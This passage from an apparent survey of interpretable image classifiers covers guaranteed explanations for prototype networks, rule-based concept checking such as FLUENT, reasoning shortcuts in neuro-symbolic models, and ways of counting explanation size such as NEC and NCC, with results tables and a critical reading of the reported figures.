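The other two versions use distances. The similarity between a patch and a prototype falls as the distance between them grows, and a prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch. The prototypes are fixed after training, so the distances between prototypes are known. An explanation is a set of patch-prototype pairs, and including a pair reveals the distance between its patch and its prototype.

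The first method uses the triangle inequality. If $z$ is a patch and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are prototypes, then

$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \;\le\; d(z, p_i) \;\le\; d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i).$$

If a patch lies at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype lies at distance 5 from a second, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second prototype. This limits how similar the patch and the second prototype can be.

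The second method combines several distances for the same patch. Each distance places the patch on the surface of a sphere around a prototype, so two distances place it where the spheres meet. The algorithm encloses that intersection in the smallest possible new sphere. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two distances and $d$ is the distance between the prototypes, the new radius is

$$r_3 = \sqrt{r_1^2 - x^2}, \qquad x = \frac{d^2 + r_1^2 - r_2^2}{2d}.$$

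Here $x$ is the position of the new centre on the line between the prototypes, measured from the first one. If the patch is 3 from one prototype and 4 from the other, and the prototypes are 5 apart, the new radius is 2.4. A third prototype 10 from the new centre must then be between 7.6 and 12.4 from the patch. Each additional distance shrinks the sphere or leaves it the same size.

Neither method always gives the tighter bounds. If the third prototype lies on the line through the first two, beyond the second, the triangle inequality narrows the range to between 8.8 and 10.8.

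Bounds on distances give bounds on activations, which in turn give the predicted class's worst-case lead over each rival, much as in OPTIMUS-Prime. The algorithm adds pairs until the predicted class beats every rival even in the worst case, then tries to remove the pairs one at a time. These checks take only arithmetic, whereas earlier methods for pixels passed every check to a logical constraint solver.

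The bounds are safe but loose, since they allow some positions that no patch could occupy. A pair may therefore stay in the explanation because the bounds are too wide, even if the network's prediction doesn't depend on it. The final set is subset-minimal with respect to these bounds, and tighter bounds could give a smaller set.

### How large the guaranteed explanations are

The researchers trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. In the table, each cell gives the average size for all predictions, followed by the averages for correct and wrong ones. The triangle and sphere columns count pairs, and the top-k column counts prototypes. A dash means the calculation took more than two days.

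| Dataset | Patches per image | Top-k | Sphere | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 1 | 41.4 (36.9 / 61.9) | 20.2 (8.9 / 28.8) | 8.7 (6.6 / 19.4) |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 1 | 896.6 (867.6 / 940.8) | 672.9 (574.4 / 820.2) | 323.2 (276.7 / 394.3) |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 | 8.8 (8.8 / none) | 675 (675 / none) | 6.2 (6.2 / none) |
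| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 287.7 (193.6 / 525.5) | – | 546.9 (394.8 / 973.5) |
| Oxford Pet | 49 | 77.7 (67.9 / 122.8) | – | 3,755.3 (748.9 / 18,130) |
| Stanford Cars | 49 | 24.9 (12.3 / 140.6) | – | 5,072.3 (992.1 / 31,633.6) |
| CUB birds | 49 | 239.3 (217.0 / 352.0) | – | 10,653.4 (670.9 / 98,000) |

Except on CIFAR-10, the two distance methods ran on only five images per class, and the MNIST sample contained no wrong predictions. One of the CIFAR-10 figures also looks doubtful. The network is 83% accurate, so averages of 8.9 for correct predictions and 28.8 for wrong ones should give an overall average of about 12, but the reported average is 20.2.

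On every dataset except MNIST, the top-k explanations need more than ten prototypes on average. The researchers conclude that nearly all the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading, but their averages don't quite prove this. Correctly classified cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, so many individual cars may need ten or fewer. For CIFAR-100, the average is almost 90% of the 1,000 prototypes, so a short list is clearly inadequate. The researchers accept that explanations this long are hardly interpretable and present their length as a finding about the networks.

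Which method looks best depends on how one counts explanation size. For correctly classified birds, the triangle method needs 671 pairs and top-k needs 217 prototypes. The researchers multiply the top-k figure by the number of patches, which raises it to 10,632, because a prototype's activation limits its similarity to every patch. This is a fair way to compare how much information the two kinds of explanation contain, but it is less useful to a reader, who sees one prototype as one item.

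Wrong predictions need larger sets of concepts throughout, partly because a wrong answer often has a narrow lead. When every concept is held fixed, the worst-case margin equals the actual lead, so a narrow one leaves little room to remove concepts from the set.

The largest averages need more caution. The 98,000 pairs for misclassified birds are all the possible pairs (2,000 prototypes times 49 patches), and so are the 18,130 pairs for misclassified pets. Such a set is subset-minimal only if the class would no longer be guaranteed after removing any single distance, even with all the other distances for the same patch still in place. That is hard to believe, and loose bounds or rounding errors seem a more likely cause. The paper mentions that software libraries make errors when computing distances and that the researchers sometimes widened the bounds for this reason. Judging by the averages,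 only about a tenth of the sampled birds were misclassified, but they raised the overall average from 671 to 10,653.

The link between size and error also appears in work on pixels, where it doesn't depend on these bounds. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for minimal sets of pixels that preserve the network's answer when every other pixel changes by up to 5%. For one network on MNIST, these sets contained 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier given both the explanation's size and the network's confidence identified wrong answers with 82% accuracy in a test where half the answers were wrong. Size alone was about as informative as confidence alone.

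Training can make guaranteed sets smaller. When Wu and colleagues trained the same network to resist deliberately misleading input changes, the average set for correct answers shrank from 177 to 128 pixels, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.9%. These averages exclude images that need no pixels held fixed because no permitted change can alter the answer. The share of such images among the correct answers rose from 4% to 52%. Counting them as explanations of size zero would lower the averages to about 170 and 61 pixels.

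### Other kinds of prototype network

In August 2026, Soria, Grastien and colleagues, who also produced the penguin example, extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. *Beyond $L_2$* compares five designs. The table gives the average number of prototypes in the smaller of the available prototype-based explanations, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | CUB birds |
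|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 (82.8%) | 99 (89.3%) | 314 (83.9%) |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 (82.5%) |
| PIP-Net | 103 (80.5%) | 30 (88.7%) | 18 (82.7%) |
| TesNet | 295 (81.9%) | about 16 (93.2%) | 58 (86.8%) |
| Gaussian prototypes | 257 (72.8%) | 63 (87.5%) | 95 (81.4%) |

PIP-Net does well because its similarities for each patch are positive and add up to 1, so its design already includes the upper limit that OPTIMUS-Prime has to impose. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 to a patch, the similarities of all the others can add up to at most 0.1.

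The second reason is that PIP-Net's head has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero. An explanation can start with the prototypes that have a positive weight for the predicted class, which determine that class's score exactly. It then adds prototypes only where another class could still reach that score. In ProtoPNet, nearly every prototype affects every class, so each one left out adds uncertainty about the scores.

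Soria and colleagues conclude that sparse heads without negative weights suit formal guarantees better. The results support this for flowers and birds, where PIP-Net had the shortest explanations and was 1 to 2.5 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet. On pets, however, TesNet's explanations were shorter than PIP-Net's. They used 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it had ten per class as on the other datasets, while PIP-Net's used 30. TesNet was also the most accurate network on pets, so a short guaranteed explanation doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

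The distance methods remain unpredictable. In the earlier experiments, the sphere method gave larger sets than the triangle inequality wherever both finished. In the new ones, it gave much smaller sets for ProtoPNet, with 733 pairs on the pets compared with 7,869. On the birds, the sphere method took 41 minutes per image on average, compared with one second for top-k, and both distance methods ran out of time for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

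Soria and colleagues prefer to compare networks by relative size, the share of all possible items that an explanation includes. By that measure, PIP-Net's best result on flowers is 0.2%, from an explanation with 250 pairs. The share is tiny because the network has so many possible pairs of patches and prototypes. Adding prototypes that no explanation used would reduce the share further without shortening any explanation.

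## Checking concepts against rules about the subject matter

A guarantee that must hold for every combination of concepts must also hold for combinations that never occur. People who know the subject can often exclude these in advance with rules such as "nothing is both a car and a bird" or "a wheel implies a vehicle". Such rules can remove redundant explanations and show whether the concepts detected in an image are consistent with each other.

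### How a dependency creates extra explanations

The obvious way to use a rule is to ignore impossible cases when testing whether an explanation guarantees the answer. Cooper and Amgoud show that this can produce more explanations instead of fewer. In one of their examples, with "wheel" and "vehicle" in place of the abstract features, a classifier answers "yes" whenever an image contains no wheel:

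| Image | Wheel | Vehicle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | No | No | Yes |
| Boat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Car | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impossible under the rule | Yes | No | No |

If all four rows count, the only subset-minimal explanation for the empty field is "no wheel". "No vehicle" does not guarantee a "yes", because the last row has no vehicle but does have a wheel. Once the rule removes that row, "no vehicle" becomes a second explanation, although the classifier does not use vehicles. It guarantees a "yes" only because an image without a vehicle has no wheel either.

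Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by comparing the possible cases each one covers. A *coverage-based explanation* must guarantee the answer in every case it covers, and no other explanation with that guarantee may cover all the same cases and more. This rules out "no vehicle", which covers only the field, because "no wheel" covers both the field and the boat.

The coverage-based definition can greatly reduce the number of explanations. Suppose there are 21 features, the classifier uses only the last one, and a rule makes that feature present exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. If all 21 are present, any 10 of the first 20 guarantee the classifier's output, which gives 184,756 superfluous explanations. The coverage-based definition leaves only one explanation, the last feature.

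Two explanations can also cover exactly the same cases, as "beak" and "feathers" do if every animal with a beak has feathers and vice versa. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps one explanation from each such group. Coverage cannot show which of the two the classifier uses, so the definition may keep the wrong one.

### Checking only a sample

Testing whether an explanation is coverage-based is harder than testing whether it guarantees the answer. The test has to rule out every explanation with wider coverage, which can mean searching all possible cases for a counterexample to each one. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the problem is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than co-NP, where the simpler test belongs.

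They therefore propose checking only a sample. With $m$ sampled cases and $n$ features, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes on the order of $mn^2$ steps, and finding a coverage-based one on the order of $m^2n^2$. For 10,000 images and 300 concepts, that is about 900 million and 9 trillion steps. The method also works for a network that nobody could write as a formula.

The guarantee then holds only for the sampled images. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if A and B are both present, or if C and D are both present. If no sampled image contains A without B, "A" alone counts as an explanation.

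Explanations of different cases can also contradict each other. In a sample of animals, "milks its young" might explain why a mouse counts as a mammal, and "lays eggs" why an eagle does not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations conflict. Cooper and Amgoud prove that such conflicts can arise when the test covers only a sample of cases, but not when it covers every possible case. They also list shorter explanations as an advantage of sampling. But these explanations are shorter because the sample lacks counterexamples, so a score for explanation size can improve when the evidence is worse.

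### FLUENT: choosing among experts' rules

Photographs pose a further difficulty because the rules describe what is in the picture, but a program has only the outputs of its concept detectors. One detector may find a wheel where another finds no vehicle. FLUENT, a system by Mirhaji and colleagues, allows for such errors when it chooses a rule.

Experts supply one or more rules for each class, stating which concepts must be present or absent. On top of a pretrained encoder, the researchers train a head that predicts the class and a separate linear detector for each concept. They then measure how often each of these makes each kind of mistake. The bee experiment has three rules:

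- A bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.
- A hairy leg bee has a fuzzy body and dense hair on its hind legs.
- A green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on its hind legs.

FLUENT assumes that exactly one rule holds for each image. No two rules can hold together, but the rules cover only 9 of the 16 possible combinations of the four concepts. For example, a green sweat bee that carries no pollen satisfies none of the rules, but FLUENT cannot detect this and still returns one.

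The score of a rule $r$ is

$$w(r) = \Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell_r) \sum_{c \,\models\, r}\; \prod_{i \in r} \Pr(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i).$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the predicted class and $\ell_r$ is the rule's class. For each concept $i$ in the rule, $\hat c_i$ is the detector's output and $c_i$ is the true state. The sum runs over every combination of true states that satisfies the rule. FLUENT divides each score by the total for all rules to get a confidence, and picks the highest.

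Suppose every detector is right 90% of the time and each concept is present in half of the bees. The head picks the correct class 90% of the time and each wrong class 5% of the time. For one photograph, the head predicts "bumble bee", but the detectors find a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs, and no green or pollen. The bumble bee rule scores 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.020, the hairy leg rule scores 0.05 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.010, and the sweat bee rule scores almost nothing. FLUENT chooses "bumble bee" with 67% confidence, in effect treating the dense hair detection as a mistake. If the dense hair detector were right 95% of the time, the hairy leg rule would score highest, with 51% confidence.

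The formula includes only the detectors for concepts that the rule mentions, which favours short rules. If the detectors were no better than coin tosses, their outputs would multiply the sweat bee's score by 1/16 and the other two scores by only 1/4. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the confidence as a true probability.

### Results with 12 encoders

The main test used artificial images with 16 concepts and three classes. Each class has two rules, and each rule mentions eight concepts, so no rule has an advantage because of its length. "Rule recovered" is the percentage of 300 test images for which FLUENT chose the correct rule. "Class from rule" is the percentage for which the chosen rule at least belonged to the correct class.

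| Encoder | Class from head | Concept detectors | Rule recovered | Class from rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 92.8 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) | 99.0 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 99.0 |
| SwinV2-S | 99.3 | 91.9 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (fine-tuned) | 99.3 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 99.3 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-1k) | 99.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 99.0 |
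| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP 2) | 99.0 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 97.7 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 39.0 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-50 (A1h) | 51.0 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 77.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (not fine-tuned) | 94.7 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 94.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 40.3 | 73.6 | 47.7 | 67.3 |

With the ConvNeXt encoder that was not fine-tuned, the concept detectors were barely better than chance, yet the class from the rule was right for 94% of images. Nearly all of that accuracy must come from the head. The right rule was recovered 54% of the time, and choosing at random between the class's two rules would have recovered it about 47% of the time. When the head is already accurate, a rule that gives the correct class is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are correct. For the three ResNets, which had poor heads, the concepts raised accuracy by 27 to 46 percentage points.

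On the bee photographs, rule recovery ranged from 43.8% to 98.2%. The class given by the recovered rule was less accurate than the head's own prediction for all 12 encoders, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. Each bee class has only one rule, so recovering the rule is the same task as naming the class. Nobody checked which features were visible in each photograph, so every sweat bee counts as carrying pollen. All 600 test photographs were also among the images used to estimate the head's error rates, which may make the results look better than they should.

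The head never receives the detectors' outputs, so the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision, as Mirhaji and colleagues caution. With the torchvision ResNet-50, the rule belonged to a different class from the classifier's answer in two thirds of the artificial images. FLUENT keeps the classifier's answer, so its explanation would then pair a label with a rule for another class. In this case the rule describes the image more accurately than the label does, but it cannot be the reason the classifier chose that label.

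*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, CoReX, that learns its rules from the classifier's answers. CoReX extracts concepts from the network's last convolutional layer and records their relative positions. It then searches for logical rules that reproduce the answers, such as "teapot if the spout is right of the handle". The rules matched the classifier on 98.6% to 100% of images. This high agreement is unsurprising, because the rules seem to have been scored on the same images they were learned from, and the learner can add a separate rule for an image that fits no general rule.

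Finzel and colleagues ran a more informative test by masking filters in the network. They first switched off low-relevance filters, then also those that appear in the rules. For a network that separates normal faces from faces with rearranged features, the second step cut the F1 score on training images from 0.99 to 0.30. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.) For a network that separates teapots from vases, the score stayed at 1.00, so that network could classify the training images without the concepts in its rules.

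### Wrong concepts that obey the rule

Concepts can satisfy a rule on every image and still be wrong. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose its network confuses the two:

| In the image | Detected | Correct action | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
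| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

Constraint satisfaction is 100%, but the pedestrian and red-light concepts are both wrong whenever only one of the two is present. This is a *reasoning shortcut*. Each score stands for a different concept from the one it is named after, whereas in leakage a score carries extra information alongside its named concept. If an ambulance reused these detectors with a new rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it would ignore pedestrians.

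The models in this research, called neuro-symbolic predictors, pass concept scores from a neural network to rules that people wrote. Developers usually train them only on the final answers, because labelling concepts is expensive. Training therefore favours any concepts that yield the right answers. Marconato and colleagues count the possibilities as

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\},$$

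where $g$ is a combination of true concepts, $\alpha$ maps it to the combination that the network detects, and $\beta$ is the rule. In the driving example, "neither" must map to itself, but each of the other three combinations can map to any of the three that mean "stop". That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which only one is correct.

More images of the same four kinds would not reduce this number. Yang and colleagues proved that if some answer in the data fits more than one combination of concepts, a flexible enough network can have zero loss on the answers while its loss on the concepts grows without limit (theorem presented in Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*).

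Some rules exclude more shortcuts than others. "Nothing is both a car and a bird" still holds if the two names are swapped, but "a wheel implies a vehicle" does not, because a boat without wheels would then count as a wheel without a vehicle. Excluding swaps does not generally exclude every shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that rules based on modular arithmetic can still hold after every value shifts cyclically by the same amount.

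FLUENT's bee rules have a similar weakness. "Green head and thorax" and "pollen on the hind legs" occur only in the sweat bee rule, which requires both, so swapping them would never change which rule holds. Training each detector on labelled examples of its concept protects against such a swap.

### Rule satisfaction and concept accuracy side by side

Marconato and colleagues measured the problem on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left. They compared DeepProbLog, which gives zero probability to any answer that breaks the rules, with CBM-AUC, a bottleneck model that learns how to combine its concepts. The F1 scores here run from 0 to 100.

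| Model and training | Rules obeyed | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, actions only | Always | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy penalty | Always | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | Always | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | Always | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts trained first, then frozen | Always | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | No guarantee | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the values of each concept. Perfect compliance with the rules coincided with the worst concepts in the table. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. Even with full concept labels, the concept score was only near 60, so shortcuts explain only part of the gap from 100. Some concepts are probably hard to detect, and the labels for concepts relevant to left turns are poor.

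### Remedies and their measured effect

If the concepts are separate objects, such as two handwritten digits to be added, a network can process each one on its own. When the training data included every pair of digits, this reduced the share of accurate models that used shortcuts from 83–100%, depending on the method, to zero.

The method failed when Marconato and colleagues trained it on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The table gives the F1 score for the digits in that experiment. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, two other ways of training with rules, penalise violations of those rules.

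| Remedy added | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rebuilding the image from the concepts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the F1 scores for the sums were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1, so the answers gave almost no sign that the digits were wrong. No single remedy worked reliably, and no combination fixed Semantic Loss, probably because it predicts the answer with a separate neural layer.

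Training on a second task that uses the same concepts was more effective. In another digit experiment, models that learned only sums had concept scores of about 0, and models that learned only products scored between 38 and 78. Learning both raised the scores to between 98 and 100. In the driving example, adding the rule "sound the horn if there is a pedestrian" would leave only 4 of the 27 mappings that fit. This would rule out the swap, although the network could still be wrong about whether a red light accompanies a pedestrian.

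In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) present rsbench, a benchmark that includes a program for counting shortcuts before training a model. They also tested five kinds of model on artificial traffic scenes, then changed the rules to allow for emergencies. A concept bottleneck trained with some concept labels had the highest concept score (0.61) but the lowest action score under the new rules (0.45). A network built on CLIP had the lowest concept score (0.43) and the highest action score (0.81). Better concepts did not lead to better actions in this comparison, although the bottleneck's simple linear head may have limited its action score, and extracting concepts from the CLIP network adds noise.

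When a shortcut cannot be ruled out, a model can still represent its uncertainty by spreading probability over every set of concepts that fits the data. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows that models that treat concepts as independent can be overconfident instead. Suppose a car must stop for either a red light or a pedestrian, but the data do not determine which. If the model gives each an independent probability of 50%, there is a 25% chance that neither is present, which contradicts the need to stop. The model can avoid this contradiction by giving one of them a probability of 100%, but it may be the wrong one.

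## How many concepts an explanation needs

A person can notice that a network has mistaken a pedestrian for a red light only if the explanation is short enough to check. But an explanation's length can be counted in several ways, and for a single model the counts can range from five to several thousand.

### Four ways to count

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, built a model, M-CBM, that shows how much the counts can differ. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a trained classifier's embeddings, and GPT-4.1 named each of its units and labeled about 1,000 images per concept. They then used those labels to train a new layer that scores each concept, and a linear head turns the scores into a class. They did this for CUB birds, ImageNet, and ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion photographs in seven classes.

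| Quantity | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the vocabulary | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Autoencoder units active in an average image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Non-zero weights per class, on average | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Different concepts that those weights use | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |

De Santis and colleagues set the value in the third row by adjusting the penalty on the head until each class had five non-zero weights on average. Understanding one class therefore takes about five concepts, but understanding the whole ImageNet model takes 2,343.

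A fourth kind of count is the number of concepts that account for most of a class's score. For DN-CBM, the bottleneck built on CLIP, Rao and colleagues count the concepts needed to reach 90% of the original score. De Santis and colleagues instead add up the sizes of all contributions, ignoring their signs, and count the concepts needed to reach 95% of that total. Suppose four concepts contribute 5, 3, 2 and −4 points, for a score of 6. If we add the largest positive contributions first, two concepts pass 90% of the score, but they add up to 8 and leave out the only evidence against the class. Under the rule that ignores signs, all four concepts are needed.

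### Few concepts per image, or few in total

An explanation can use few concepts for each image without using few for the dataset. Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, call the first property *sparsity* and the second *parsimony*. Their method, PACE, extracts concepts post hoc from vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They separate the two properties with a pair of small examples, each with three images:

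| | Strengths in image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse but not parsimonious | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Parsimonious but not sparse | ½, ½, 0 | ½, 0, ½ | 0, ½, ½ |

In the first example, each image needs one concept, but the vocabulary contains a redundant fourth concept that is the average of the other three. In the second, no concept is redundant, but every image needs two of the three.

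Wang and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of concepts whose strength in an image is close to zero. If the second example had 97 more concepts that no image used, its sparsity would rise from 33% to 98%, but its explanations would be no shorter. The same effect appears in their results on a dataset of flowers, where the older method LIME has a sparsity of 0.54 and PACE has 0.48. LIME has 768 entries, one for each number in the transformer's embedding, while PACE has 100 concepts. That leaves about 353 active entries per image for LIME and 52 for PACE, so LIME's explanations are almost seven times as long despite its better sparsity score.

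Parsimony refers to the number of concepts, which the user of PACE chooses. Wang and colleagues chose 100 after preliminary tests and used it for every dataset, including an artificial one with four colours on a black background. About three concepts were active in each of those images, so the explanations were short, but a vocabulary of 100 concepts is not parsimonious for four colours.

### Random concepts

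Designers of bottleneck models often allow hundreds of concepts because accuracy rises with the number. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves that this rise can happen even if the concepts are meaningless. In the theorem, each "concept" is an untrained random vector, and its score is its dot product with the embedding. The theorem concerns how well a linear classifier on these scores can approximate one on the embedding itself.

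Let $d$ be the length of the embedding, $k$ the number of random concepts and $w$ the weights of the classifier to be imitated. The expected squared error of the best imitation satisfies

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\|w\|_2^2 \;\text{ if } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \;\text{ if } k \ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most.

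A head on $k$ random scores can reproduce any set of weights in the space spanned by the $k$ random vectors. On average, that space contains a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. Once there are $d$ vectors, they span the whole embedding space, so the head can undo the random mixing exactly. With an embedding of 512 numbers, 128 random concepts lower the bound by a quarter, and 512 eliminate the error.

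High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are meaningful unless something limits how many of them the head can combine. Limiting the vocabulary would work, but it may exclude concepts that the task needs. Srivastava and colleagues limit the *number of effective concepts* (NEC) instead, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

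Here $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. To reach a target NEC, they train a series of heads with successively weaker penalties on the weights, pick the head with the closest NEC, and delete its smallest weights until it matches the target exactly. They compare models by their accuracy at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a user to inspect without much effort, and by their average accuracy at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

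The table compares the random layer with two trained ones. LF-CBM (Oikarinen et al., 2023) gets its concepts from a language model and learns to score them using CLIP. VLG-CBM (Srivastava et al.) also starts with a language model's list, but then uses an object detector to search for each concept in the training images. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5, followed by the average over the six levels.

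| Encoder and dataset | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6 / 77.5 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.5 / 47.2 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 65.7 / 66.5 |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.4 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0 / 39.6 | 52.9 / 62.2 | 59.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.9 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 69.1 | 75.8 / 75.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5 / 62.0 | 60.3 / 67.9 | 73.2 / 74.0 |

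With CLIP's embeddings, limiting the number of concepts widens the accuracy gap between the random layer and LF-CBM, as intended. On ImageNet, the random layer is 23 points behind on average, but 35 points behind when each class can use only five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at an NEC of 5 is a good measure of how much meaning the concept layer has captured.

The ResNet-18 result on CUB contradicts this. Five random concepts per species gave 68.9% accuracy, 15 points better than LF-CBM and only about 8 points below the original classifier. That ResNet-18 was trained on the same bird species, so its embedding probably separates them so well that almost any few directions are enough to tell them apart. Training also selects the five concepts for each species from a pool of 512 random ones, and NEC doesn't limit the size of that pool. A low NEC makes a test fairer,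 but the test still has to report the result for random concepts at the same NEC.

Methods can also reach the same NEC in very different ways. In the head of LM4CV, a 2023 model, every class uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 limits the model to five concepts in total. That is too few to distinguish the 200 bird species in CUB, where its accuracy with CLIP was 3.6%.

### Showing only the top five

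If a model is trained without a limit on the number of concepts, its five most important concepts may explain little of its prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. The prediction changed for 49% of images with LF-CBM, 81% with LaBo (another model that takes its concepts from a language model) and 98% with LM4CV. For one bird, LaBo's five strongest concepts contributed 0.02 points each, while all the others together contributed more than 41.

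With VLG-CBM, only 0.12% of predictions changed, because the researchers had already trained that model to an NEC of 5 and there was little left to delete. The result still supports their advice to limit the number of concepts during training instead of shortening the list afterwards.

### Nonsense words at an even smaller size

The 2026 paper by De Santis and colleagues makes the results for VLG-CBM look much weaker. In VLG-CBM, the language model lists concepts separately for each class, and the detector looks for a concept only in images of the class it was listed for, so a concept listed for only one species is nearly the same as a label for that species.

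De Santis and colleagues checked this by replacing every concept with a random word after the prefix "bird", such as "bird pizza", and changing nothing else. The model came close to the original classifier's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random ones when few were allowed. A size limit evidently can't catch leakage that enters through the training labels, because a model whose concepts encode the class will be highly accurate even with very short explanations.

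They also object to NEC itself, because it limits how many concepts a model with few classes can use. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts. Images of the same class can look very different. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, include peeled ones and ones growing in a field. A class may therefore need many concepts to cover all its variants, even if each image needs only a few.

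Their alternative is the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC), the count that ignores signs. If $u_j$ is the absolute value of concept $j$'s score times its weight for a class, and $u_{(1)}, u_{(2)}, \dots$ are these values from largest to smallest, then

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \text{average of } \min\Big\{n : \sum_{s=1}^{n} u_{(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{j} u_j\Big\},$$

where the average runs over all images and all classes. They set $\tau$ to 0.95. With $\tau = 1$, every non-zero contribution counts and NCC equals NEC.

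As predicted, switching from NEC to NCC made the most difference to M-CBM on the skin lesion dataset, which has seven classes. Accuracy there rose from 69.4% at an NEC of 5 to 72.8% at an NCC of 5, and the number of concepts in use rose from 29 to 47. On CUB and ImageNet, accuracy rose by only about one point.

One weakness of NCC is that it averages over all classes, so 999 of every 1,000 counts on ImageNet concern classes the model did not predict. De Santis and colleagues mention that one could count concepts only for the predicted class, whose explanation is the one a user would read.

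### What a short explanation costs in accuracy

De Santis and colleagues compared four kinds of bottleneck at the same NCC. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent at an NCC of 5, followed by the average over the levels from 5 to 30. The VLG-CBM results are for the corrected version, in which the detector checks every image for every concept. They left VLG-CBM out of the ImageNet comparison because those checks would have taken about 300 days on one GPU.

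| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM | 73.7 / 74.2 | 72.8 / 75.5 | 72.2 / 73.6 |
| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.1 / 72.3 | 64.6 / 72.6 | – |
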